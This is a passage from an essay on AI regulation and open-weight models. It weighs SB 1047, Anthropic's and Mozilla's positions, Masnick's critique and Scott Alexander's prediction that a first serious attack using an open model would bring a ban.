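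The argument holds for people who share Howard's view of release, but not for Mozilla, which named the clause it disliked and said what was missing. It also assumes that a bill needs open-weight developers' support. A legislator may only need them to oppose it less strongly, and the amendments to SB 1047 may have softened their opposition somewhat.

As Mowshowitz summarises its position, Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and release only after the developer has reduced the risks. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the company would in effect ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That may be right for models whose safeguards users can remove, and no procedure for changing a threshold would resolve this disagreement about release.

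Other people worried about AI would rather not fight over open weights. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. He does not expect open weights to be sustainable in the long run, but thinks a campaign against them now would use up all the AI safety movement's political capital and still fail. He would support policies that are good for other reasons even if they hurt open weights, as long as their advocates admitted the harm.

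Alexander is patient because he expects the first serious attack that uses an open model to bring a ban, probably while the damage is still limited. He reasons that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly to them. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give some warning. He admits that his prediction could fail for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that AI might go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous before anyone tried one.

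If Alexander is right about the reaction, open-weight developers have more to fear from a frightened legislature than from a regulator that can change a threshold. An upward-only clause or a burden of proof would not stop legislators from passing a new law in a week. Published test results showing that most open models had been harmless might do more to narrow that law, so developers have some reason to accept reporting duties at a lower threshold than they would like.
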